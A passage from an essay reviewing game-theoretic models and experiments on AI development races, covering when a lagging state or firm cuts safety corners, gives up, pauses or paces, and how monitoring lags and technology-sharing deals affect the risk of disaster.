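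A commenter on the post asked how AI developers could form a view about decisiveness and whether anyone could influence it. The reply suggested regularly surveying developers about when they expect particular milestones, to measure their uncertainty. Such surveys would be useful, but they would share the weakness of the paper's proxy unless they also covered who was likely to reach the milestones first.

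Decisiveness may also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in early research and high in the final stages, so they recommend openness early on and secrecy near the end. The recalculated figures weaken the case for early openness, but they support the view that any race becomes more dangerous as the path becomes clearer. The paper treats m as fixed and known to both states, and suggests relaxing both assumptions. A state that thinks luck will decide the race might still cut corners if it believes its rival thinks otherwise. For the same reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous.

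## Models in which a laggard gives up or gambles

In the models covered so far, a laggard that learns it is behind can cut corners but can't leave the race. Economists who study patent races have long let firms drop out in their models, and they find that a visible lead can end a race almost as soon as it starts.

### Dropping out of patent races

Suppose a patent is worth 20, and each step of the research needed to win it takes a year and costs 3. The leader has two steps left and the laggard has three. With no rival, the laggard would spend 9 to win 20, a profit of 11. But if both continue, the leader wins in two years and the laggard loses the 6 it has spent. The laggard can't make the leader quit, because the leader makes 14 by continuing whatever the laggard does. A laggard that can see all this drops out at once.

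Now suppose the laggard can't see its rival's progress and thinks the rival is equally likely to have two or four steps left. If the laggard carries on, it expects to make 11 or lose 6 with equal probability, an average profit of 2.5. It therefore stays in the race, even if the rival has only two steps left and the laggard is certain to lose.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a laggard may drop out even when it could still win. In the basic model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and neither firm can gain experience faster than the other. The patent would repay the research of one firm but not of two. Both firms lose money early on, when a discovery is unlikely. The leader will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is profitable even against a rival, and the laggard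 will then have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the laggard drops out at the start rather than lose money until then, however small the leader's advantage.

This argument fails if the laggard has a chance of becoming the favourite. If research has two stages, a lucky laggard might complete the first stage before the leader does, and the former leader might then quit. A laggard can also get ahead if firms see each other's research efforts only after a delay, because it can speed up before the leader responds. Fudenberg and his co-authors find that as the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny lead is again enough to drive the laggard out.

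John Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), includes joint work with Christopher Harris on how big a lead must be to make a rival give up. The answer depends on the distance to the finish, how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. In one of the models with Harris, a firm gains a strategic advantage from caring only about stopping its rival from winning. A state that fears its rival's AI more than it wants its own would be in a similar position. Laggards are slower to give up when Vickers adds chance. In one such model, both firms cut their efforts sharply once one pulls ahead, but neither stops completely until the race is over.

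None of these models includes a disaster. The laggard gives up to save money, which is a weak motive for a state that considers AI vital to its security. In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, racing requires no spending, so a laggard would concede only if it preferred a careful rival's victory to a gamble of its own.

### When a gamble is better than conceding

As in the Armstrong model, conceding to a leader with safety level s is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. Suppose that the laggard could instead cut its safety level to t, which would give it a probability q of winning. If it failed, the leader would win as before. The gamble is therefore worth

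qt + (1 − q)(1 − e)s,

which is more than conceding is worth whenever

t > (1 − e)s.

The comparison no longer depends on q, the chance of winning. A failed gamble leaves the laggard no worse off here, so even a slim chance is worth taking if victory would be better than defeat. The laggard is therefore much harder to discourage than a firm in a patent race, which has to weigh its chance of winning against the cost of research.

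If the leader takes full precautions, conceding is worth 0.7 to a laggard with an enmity of 0.3, and 0.1 to one with an enmity of 0.9. The first laggard will accept up to a 30 percent risk of disaster to win, and the second will accept up to 90 percent. Suppose both face the same visible gap of 0.5 and luck plays no part, so a laggard has to cut its safety level to just under 0.5 to overtake. The less hostile laggard prefers to concede, so the leader can take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. The more hostile one would overtake, so the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.56 to stay in front, which creates a 44 percent risk.

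The rule also explains Emery-Xu and colleagues' result that the laggard's safety level approaches 1 − e times the leader's as luck disappears, where e is enmity. As long as it can still win, the laggard keeps lowering its safety level until winning would be barely better than losing. In the example, it stops at a safety level of 0.7 when enmity is 0.3 and about 0.06 when enmity is 0.9.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also calculate each side's payoff when luck plays no part. The laggard's payoff is (1 − e)Δ/e until the gap, Δ, reaches the enmity, e, and 1 − e beyond that. Up to that point, a laggard is better off the further behind it is, because the leader can take more precautions. With an enmity of 0.3, the laggard's payoff rises from 0 when the two are level to 0.7 when the gap is 0.3. A laggard in this position would benefit from showing the leader how weak it was.

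### When the loser's tests are dangerous too

A sure loser's recklessness is harmless in these calculations because only the winner ever uses its AI. In practice, both sides may carry out dangerous tests during the race. Emery-Xu and his co-authors allow for this in an extension of their model, where overall safety is a weighted average of the two sides' safety levels, with a weight of γ (between 0.5 and 1) on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's.

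Suppose γ is 0.75, the leader takes full precautions, and the laggard, which is certain to lose, has a safety level of 0.1. Overall safety is then 0.775, so there is a 22.5 percent risk of disaster in a race that would otherwise have none.

The laggard would suffer from this disaster too, so its chance of winning now matters. Suppose it can either concede and take full precautions, or gamble with a safety level of 0.5. It never gambles if its enmity is 0.3, but at 0.9 it gambles if its chance of winning is above about 2.3 percent. A laggard with no real chance of winning now has a reason to be careful, but only a weak one if it is very hostile.

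The extension also makes states less careful in general. When no state knows its own capability, each multiplies its usual safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). If γ is 0.5 and enmity is 0.9, the safety level in the paper's main illustration, without luck, falls from 0.8 to 0.44. Emery-Xu and his co-authors attribute this to some of the benefit of a state's precautions now going to its rival. In their simulations for public information, risk also rises as the loser's weight grows. They reach the same conclusion for private information, but they use a formula built in the same way as the one that appears to be faulty.

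### Laggards that can win from behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race that a laggard can end at any time by deploying a technology it doesn't yet understand. The paper is a preliminary draft, but it gives the fullest account of when a laggard that knows it is behind will hold back.

Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait, and its knowledge may then rise by one level. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better and can use more safely. A state at level 1 has only the weaker version, which it barely understands. A state at level 3 can deploy the technology without risk.

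Figures from one of the draft's charts illustrate this. When a laggard at level 1 deploys its technology, it has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 2 can deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1 percent chance of disaster. The draft's assumptions allow each deployment to have a 14 percent chance of ending the race, in either a win or a disaster. If it does, the laggard's deployment wins 3 percent of the time and the level 2 state's wins 13 percent of the time. Each state has a 1 percent chance of reaching the next level after each period. The table shows new calculations of the total risk of disaster for these figures.

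| Enmity (e) | What the laggard does | Risk with the laggard one level behind | Risk once it catches up at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Gambles | 41% | 6.8% |

With very low enmity, neither state deploys anything until one of them has fully mastered the technology. With an enmity of 0.3, the leader deploys the well-understood version and the laggard holds back. A highly hostile laggard deploys its dangerous technology, even though doing so is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If the laggard catches up, it can achieve the same performance far more safely, and the risk falls by more than 30 percentage points.

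Of the laggard's attempts that end the race, 3 in 14 are safe, compared with 13 in 14 of the leader's. By the break-even rule, gambling is better than conceding if 3/14 is more than (1 − e) × 13/14, which requires an enmity, e, above 0.77. The full calculation gives a slightly higher threshold, about 0.79, because it allows for the growth of knowledge.

More generally, Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard gambles only if both enmity is high and its existing technology has a good enough chance of winning. They prove this for cases where the well-understood version of the technology is very safe, the newest version is moderately risky, and progress is either very slow or very fast. Their numerical results suggest it holds more widely. The general pattern also holds when they add more states, remove the perfectly safe level of knowledge, or let disasters harm only the state that causes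 them.

This seems to contradict the Armstrong model, in which a wide visible gap is safe and a narrow one is dangerous. The results differ because a laggard in the Armstrong model has to outperform the leader to win, whereas in the Stafford model it can win with inferior technology if the leader hasn't yet succeeded. Close rivals are also less of a threat to each other's safety in the Stafford model, because they choose between a few distinct versions of the technology, so they can't undercut each other by tiny amounts.

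In both models, a hopeless laggard is still fairly safe. Stafford and his co-authors find that a laggard whose technology has very little chance of working will hold back, however hostile it is. A laggard is dangerous when it is clearly behind but has something it could deploy. To predict how a rival state will behave, we would therefore need to know what it could do with the systems it already has, as well as how far behind it is.

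Stafford and his co-authors find that the leader sometimes takes more risks to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. They also warn that greater openness could turn incapable laggards into capable ones and tempt a leader to exploit a lead that it expects to lose. When there is more than one equilibrium, their results are for the least dangerous one, so they may understate the risk.

The draft notes that helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying might be as effective as helping the laggard catch up, and that reducing enmity may be better than either. In its model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

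Making the technology safer, by contrast, sometimes increases the total risk of disaster. Stafford and his co-authors call this *risk compensation*: states may start to use a dangerous technology once it becomes a little less dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the states' choices depend on the risk of deploying the most powerful version a state can build. If that risk is above about 20 percent, both states wait, and they use a weaker version if the laggard catches up. If it is below about 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately. By the draft's figures, cutting the risk of each such deployment from 21 percent to 16 percent would raise the total risk from about 4 percent to 17 percent. The jump is probably so large because the states have so few options. The problem is less likely at high enmity, because states are often already using their most dangerous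 technology.

### Which side would agree to pause

A laggard's willingness to gamble also affects whether a mutual pause can last. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control over AI would have to be for a leader and a laggard each to prefer pausing. They call this harm C and measure it against the benefit of winning safely, which is 1. A state that loses to a safe rival receives 1 − e, as in the Armstrong model. Luck also affects the outcome, and their main figures correspond to a decisiveness of 10.

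If its rival pauses, a state will pause too when

C ≥ [e/(1 − s)] × (1 − exp(−10(1 − s))) × L − 1.

Here s, the safety level of a state that races, is 0.85, and L is the state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. A laggard has a high L, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. A similar formula covers the case in which the rival races. The table gives the minimum values of C from both formulas for an enmity of 0.9.

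| Decision | Capabilities level | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.3 | 0 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Leader pauses if the laggard races | 7.9 | 0 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader races | 7.9 | 15.9 |

When the two states are level and C is between 1.3 and 7.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise. With a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because racing would endanger a victory it can expect anyway. The laggard joins the pause only if a loss of control would be at least 3.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Roussel and his co-authors call the situation below that threshold "Subversion". If enmity were 0.3, the threshold would fall to about 0.5.

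In this example, a laggard that races against a pausing leader wins about 18 percent of the time, and if it wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk from "subversion" is therefore under 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both states race. However, Roussel and his co-authors assume that the race ends when one side wins and that only the winner's precautions matter. They acknowledge that a losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence, which would add to the danger.

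In their model both states know the gap. They conjecture that uncertainty about it would make a pause easier to sustain, and we can use their formulas to check this in a simple case. Suppose both states know that one of them leads by 0.3, but neither knows which. With an enmity of 0.9, each would then pause if the other did, even if C were zero. A state that raced would gain 0.15 in performance, which usually isn't enough to reverse a gap of 0.3, and it would risk spoiling a victory it might have won anyway. Revealing which state was ahead would leave the leader willing to pause but could make the laggard start racing. Real states would rarely be this ignorant, since each knows something about its own progress.

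### Paying the laggard in technology

A leader could also offer the laggard something in return for stopping. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager propose a deal modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The laggard would give up research on the most powerful form of AI, and the leader would share some of its less advanced discoveries.

Each state's research in this model produces useful discoveries, and one of them will eventually lead to "transformative AI", though nobody knows which. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both sides. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research and the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently.

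If ordinary AI discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind won't race, perhaps even without a deal. If they bring more benefit, the laggard wants to keep doing research however far behind it is. Stafford and Trager show that a deal may then work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In their main example, both sides accept a deal only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard refuses because it still has a good chance of winning, and at three or more, the leader refuses because it has too little to fear.

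Higher stakes can help the leader and the laggard reach a deal to share technology. In the main example, the harm from losing the race to transformative AI is four times the benefit of winning it. If that harm fell to equal the benefit, the laggard would accept a deal whatever the gap between them, but the leader would no longer offer one, because it shares technology only out of fear of being overtaken.

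The same problem can undermine a deal in which the leader pays the laggard in money. While the laggard does no research, the gap grows until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before the payments stop, so the deal may never begin. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat. This advantage is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. In some other cases, only payments work.

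Stafford and Trager find cases in which the deal holds even though the laggard could do research in secret, because the expense of the research and the risk of accidents outweigh the small chance of winning. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares technology on a fixed schedule. The deal can then collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

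When the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, several countries close to being able to build nuclear weapons objected, and the superpowers then added provisions on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager take this as evidence that a laggard has to be a credible threat before a leader will make concessions. But they acknowledge that some studies find countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. AI may make this problem worse, since it could be difficult to share useful discoveries without also helping a laggard resume the race.

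Whether a deal is possible also depends on what each side believes about the gap. In the main example, a laggard that thinks it is one discovery behind will refuse, but it would accept if it learned it was two behind. If the true gap is three, learning this would make the laggard even keener to agree, but a leader that knows the gap has nothing to gain by agreeing.

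## Models in which rivals watch each other over time

In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, each side chooses its safety level once and can't react to the other's choice. Real developers can watch each other for years and change course. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In both papers, seeing a rival's conduct mostly makes restraint easier, because a firm that holds back can expect its rival to notice and do the same. The main exception is when two firms barely trust each other, where getting news of each other's conduct faster can make a disaster certain.

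### How far firms race when they can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each decide when to permanently stop developing their technology. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development can cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The *hazard rate*, the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. If only one firm stops, its profit shrinks as its rival advances, and the danger continues.

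Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a ceiling, a level of technology beyond which neither firm wants to go. The ceiling is the level at which a firm would rather stop even if its rival had already stopped at that same level. Such a firm has more to gain from continuing than a firm with an active rival, since it would pull ahead unopposed, but at the ceiling the hazard rate has caught up with the growth in its profit. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and stops too, so either firm can end the race at the ceiling.

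Their example is a contest in which firms compete for shares of a prize. Technology is measured by the time spent developing it. A firm's prize grows with its own technology at a rate of β = 0.3, and γ = 1 sets how strongly its share depends on being ahead. When the firms are level, a firm's progress raises its profit at a rate of β + γ/2 = 0.8. The hazard rate starts at λ₀ = 0.2 and grows at a rate of κ = 0.4, so the ceiling, T, is where

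0.2 × exp(0.4T) = 0.8,

which gives T = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5.

By the time the firms reach this ceiling, there is a 78 percent chance that a disaster has happened. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they did (γ = 0), they would stop at about 1.0, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. The firms don't race forever because they can observe each other's conduct perfectly, but competition for market share still makes them go much too far.

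The firms might stop before the ceiling, though not much before. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the race never ends before the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In the example this floor is about 1.9, by which point the chance of disaster is 44 percent. In the equilibrium they compute for these values, both firms continue to the ceiling and stop together.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

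The argument for a ceiling fails if a monitoring lag delays the news that a firm has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a simpler example in which the hazard rate is always 1, so a disaster takes one unit of time on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. The hazard is so high that firms with perfect sight of each other would both stop immediately. Measured in multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time, its prospects are worth

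- 10 if both firms stop now,
- 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes, and
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out.

A firm that stops first is betting that its rival will hear about it before a disaster happens. If news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, stopping first isn't worthwhile against a rival that will race until it hears news. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is certain in it even though both firms would much prefer that both stop.

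A lag of 15 units is very long when disasters take one unit on average. The rival would have only a 1 in 16 chance of hearing the news before a disaster, but stopping would still be about as good as racing because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. The lag matters far more when firms are less patient and the hazard is smaller. With a discount rate of 0.5 and a hazard rate of 0.6, racing forever would become an equilibrium at a mean lag of only 1.4 units, which is shorter than the average wait for a disaster.

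Faster news rules out racing forever in this example, but each firm still wants to be the second to stop. The firm that stops second has the technological lead it gained while the news was on its way. Fudenberg and Koh compare the result to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. With a short lag, the firm that stops second gains only a small lead, while both firms lose heavily from each moment of delay. The expected overshoot beyond the ceiling therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

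Waiting to see what others do can also slow a race. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may delay deploying AI to learn from their rivals' experiments. A firm in their model stays out of the market while it waits, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it keeps developing a dangerous technology.

### Why faster news can hurt when trust is low

So far, each firm has known that its rival is willing to stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for the possibility that the rival will not stop under any conditions. An earlier version of the paper uses the term *trust* for a firm's belief that its rival is willing to stop.

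Two firms that are willing to stop could both stop at an agreed moment, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news about each other makes stopping first more attractive, but it also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to stop together. A firm can keep racing past the agreed moment and stop only once it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. The sooner that confirmation comes, the lower the risk of disaster while the firm waits.

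The table gives new calculations from their formulas for a firm that sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The other values are as before, and racing forever is worth 1.18 throughout.

| Mean lag | Stop together as agreed | Wait for confirmation | Stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

When the mean lag is 4, a firm that expects its rival to honour the agreement does best by honouring it too. When the lag falls to 1, the firm does better by waiting for confirmation, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so neither firm stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a lag of 0.5, stopping first is worth slightly more than racing forever, so the firms can again avoid disaster. Disaster is certain for lags between about 0.56 and 2.3.

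Even instant news would not fully solve the problem at this level of trust. Fudenberg and Koh prove only that two firms willing to stop will race forever at most about 30 percent of the time.

In this example, faster news from monitoring makes disaster certain only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreement to stop together breaks down. These levels of trust are very low, but the example makes a joint stop very valuable. If it were less valuable, the firms would need more trust to stop at all, and the dangerous range would probably be higher.

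The result is also a reason to consider how an agreement works, as well as how quickly the parties can check it. If both sides must stop on the same day, the deal is vulnerable to a party that says it will stop once it has seen proof that the other has stopped. The fastest possible proof is best when the deal has one side stop first.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A developer that stops for good gives up far more than one that slows down for a while. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms vary their speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing, and the level it has reached is called the safety threshold. A disaster can happen at any moment while the more advanced firm's capability is above this threshold, but not while it is at or below it. When firms pace, they advance together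 along the threshold at speed g.

The firms' choices fall into three regions, depending on how the hazard rate above the threshold compares with the profit they would give up by slowing down. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, the discount rate is 3 and the hazard rate above the threshold is constant. A firm that cuts its speed from 1 to 0.5 gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α = 1. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − g)β = 0.5, so each firm loses only 0.5 when both slow down.

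- If the hazard rate is below 0.5, racing pays better than pacing even if both firms would slow down together. Permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium.
- Between 0.5 and 1, it is worth slowing down with a rival but not alone. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, the danger is great enough for a firm in the lead to slow down even if its rival never does. Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not.

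Higher risk and faster safety research therefore both encourage restraint. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a hazard rate of 0.6 would move from the middle region into the one where only pacing survives. If the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold, more patient firms also find it easier to pace, because they care more about the higher risks later in a race.

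### What the leader and laggard do in a pacing equilibrium

In the pacing equilibrium, a laggard develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, and if the threshold isn't too far behind, the two firms then pace together. The laggard hasn't conceded, and it isn't cutting corners in the usual sense. If the leader is at the safety threshold, the laggard is racing through capability levels that are already safe, so its speed adds no danger.

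Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the safety threshold, and the laggard's is 0.10. The hazard grows with distance above the threshold, but its overall effect on a racing firm is the same as that of a constant rate of 0.9. The leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while the laggard continues at 1. After 0.2 units of time both are at 0.30, and from then on they pace.

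The leader gets about 0.370 per unit of its initial profit if it waits and the laggard then paces with it. It gets 0.345 if it races immediately, and only 0.340 if it waits and the race then resumes, because it has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. With the same visible lead, the leader will therefore wait or race depending on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up.

A large lead makes waiting less attractive. With a constant hazard rate of 0.8, a leader at the safety threshold waits if its lead is at most about 0.17, and otherwise races forever. This is nearly the reverse of the Armstrong model, where a wide visible gap allows the leader to take full precautions and lose nothing as long as it stays ahead. Here, the leader loses profit for as long as it slows down alone, and a laggard that is further behind takes longer to catch up. If the hazard rate is above 1,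 the leader waits at the threshold however large its lead.

If the leader starts above the threshold, it sometimes races a little further before pausing. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

### When rivals hide their latest models

Fudenberg and Koh also work out the longest lag, L, at which firms can keep pacing if they hide their internal models until they deploy them. Both firms start by pacing, and each switches to racing only if it sees that the other has sped up.

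A firm that breaks the agreement can race in secret for L units of time. By the time its rival finds out, it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close because both firms now race at the same speed. For a constant hazard rate h, the value of cheating is

B(L) = (1 − exp(−aL))/a + exp(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + h, b = r − α + β + h and r is the discount rate. The first term is what the cheater earns before its rival reacts, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 0.4 with the values above. In the region where both racing and pacing are possible, the longest tolerable lag is the one that makes B(L) equal to this.

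With a hazard rate of 0.8, a is 2.3, b is 2.8, and the longest tolerable lag is about 0.35 units of time. The table repeats the calculation for other hazard rates and also shows the largest lead at which a leader at the threshold would wait if nothing were hidden. All the figures are new calculations from the paper's formulas.

| Hazard rate | Equilibria without a lag | Largest lead at which the leader waits | Longest lag that allows pacing |
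|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | None | None |
| 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | Racing and pacing | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing only | Any | Any |

These time units don't correspond to months or years, but a firm racing against a rival that stood still would double its profit in about 0.35 units. At a hazard rate of 0.8, pacing could survive even if firms hid their progress for about that long. At 0.6, they could hide it for only a quarter as long.

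Transparency is most useful when the hazard is moderate. When the hazard is low, the firms race even if they can see everything, and when it is high, neither wants to go beyond the safety threshold, whatever the other is hiding. A developer that thinks a disaster is only moderately likely therefore needs fresher information about its rivals than one that is very worried.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by hosting an embedded evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR. A shorter lag would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it. Both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

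This version assumes that an AI model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it, which may make hidden models look safer than they are. *Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. If hidden models could cause a disaster, a firm would have less to gain from a secret race, because it would face the danger before it earned anything. But its rival would also be in danger before knowing that the race had resumed.

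### Verification near the end of a race

Neither of these models has a point at which a rival wins the race. A state that expects the first powerful AI to settle the race might behave differently as that point approaches.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* examines such a moment with a *real-options* model, in which a player can invest now or wait and learn more. Two states decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research. A safe AGI is worth V to the state that deploys it and nothing to the other. In a disaster, each state loses D, whichever of them caused it.

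A state would rather deploy first than be beaten to it if πV is greater than I. The harm from a disaster doesn't affect this comparison, because the state would suffer the same harm if its rival's equally unsafe AGI failed. But deploying is only worthwhile at all if πV also covers the expected harm, so πV has to be greater than I + (1 − π)D. Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is 0.8. A state that fears being beaten will deploy once V passes 12.5, but deployment is only worthwhile above 37.5. The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If D doubles, the upper threshold rises to 62.5 and the lower one stays the same.

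Verification could keep states out of this region early in the race. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, a state can wait until deployment is worthwhile without fear of being beaten. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. The paper calls this "breakout" and recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, giving the loser 40 percent of the value would raise the point at which states deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, which is the best point for the two states together.

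The paper argues for breakout in words rather than deriving it from the model, which has no variable for monitoring and treats the two states as equally safe. Its formula for states with different safety levels gives the laggard a reason to hold back. If the leader's AGI would work with probability 0.8 and the laggard's with probability 0.4, the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out of the laggard's decision, because the laggard would make a disaster more likely by deploying first. If the AGI were worth 37.5, the laggard would rather let the leader deploy. It would break out only if the AGI were worth more than 125.

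Breakout is still plausible for a laggard that sees defeat as almost as bad as disaster, as in the model by Stafford and his co-authors. If winning is worth 37.5, losing is worth 0 and disaster costs 100, enmity is only about 0.27. A more hostile state would need less encouragement to break out. The warning about the end of the race therefore depends on how hostile the laggard is to the leader, and the paper doesn't show that verification would generally cause a sprint.

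### Why watching helps here but not in the Armstrong model

In the Armstrong model, a leader with a close rival has to cut its safety level in advance, in case the laggard cuts its own. If the leader could see the laggard's cut and respond in time, it could take full precautions until that happened.

In the earlier example, the two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5. When they choose once, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. The laggard loses and receives 0.3. Suppose instead that the leader takes full precautions for as long as the laggard does, and returns to 0.6 if it sees the laggard cut corners. The laggard receives 0.5 if both remain careful, so cutting corners would leave it worse off. The capability gap is the same and both teams still know it, but the risk of disaster falls from 40 percent to zero.

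This arrangement works only if the leader is likely to notice in time when the laggard cuts its safety level. If the laggard cuts to just under 0.7 unnoticed, it wins and can expect 0.7. It is therefore tempted to do so if its chance of going unnoticed is better than even. More generally, whenever the gap is smaller than the enmity, e, a laggard is tempted if this chance is above 1 − e. That threshold is 70 percent for an enmity of 0.3 and 10 percent for an enmity of 0.9. A laggard with an enmity of 1 has nothing to lose from a resumed race, so the leader can't deter it by threatening one.

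The two kinds of model are therefore compatible. Knowing that a rival is close gives a side a reason to cut corners when it has to make one irreversible choice, but it can be a reason for restraint when both sides can see and respond to each other's actions, since neither could keep an advantage for long. A real race may contain both situations. Two developers might restrain each other for years, then face something like a single choice if one deployment could settle the race before anyone had time to react.

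### What the dynamic models leave out

Neither paper by Fudenberg and Koh models a rival whose starting position is unknown. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* are identical. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows one firm to lead, but both know the initial gap. Even in the version with hidden models, the firms start level and know it. The firms also have the same maximum speed, whereas a state with far less computing power might never be able to catch up with a leader that was waiting for it.

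Both papers also assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they can see exactly how far safety research has advanced and stop at that point. Real developers disagree about where that point is, and one that placed it further ahead than its rival did would seem to the rival to be racing. The speed of safety research is also fixed, so a leader can't use its lead to fund more of it.

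Restraint may be harder to sustain with more than two firms. The argument for a ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when the others stop, but the paper's results on slow news and low trust cover only two firms. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose only once, and when a market exceeds a critical size, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

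Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but their players are firms that maximise profit. The only harm a firm suffers from losing is a gradual fall in profit as its rival advances, whereas a state might fear a sudden loss of security that no later profit could make up for. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the model by Roussel and his co-authors, treats countries as the players. But that model has only one round of choices, so it can't show how a state would respond as it watched a rival slow down.

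Secrecy about capabilities would matter most for the pacing equilibrium, in which a leader has to let a rival race towards it at full speed. If the leader couldn't see where the rival was, it couldn't tell whether the rival was behind and catching up or already ahead and pulling away.

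## Experiments and contest records in which competitors see where they stand

Depending on the model, a laggard that can see the gap might gamble, give up or wait for the leader to slow down. Studies of real contests offer some evidence about which of these responses people tend to choose. Most show how competitors behave when they know they are ahead or behind, but very few compare this with how they behave when they don't know. That comparison matters most for a government deciding whether to reveal a lead.

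### An AI race with small prizes

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online played the race described earlier, in which unsafe development moves a player one and a half steps instead of one. They played in pairs as rival technology companies. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race. Winners who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on their group, and those who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance.

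The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict how they played. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time.

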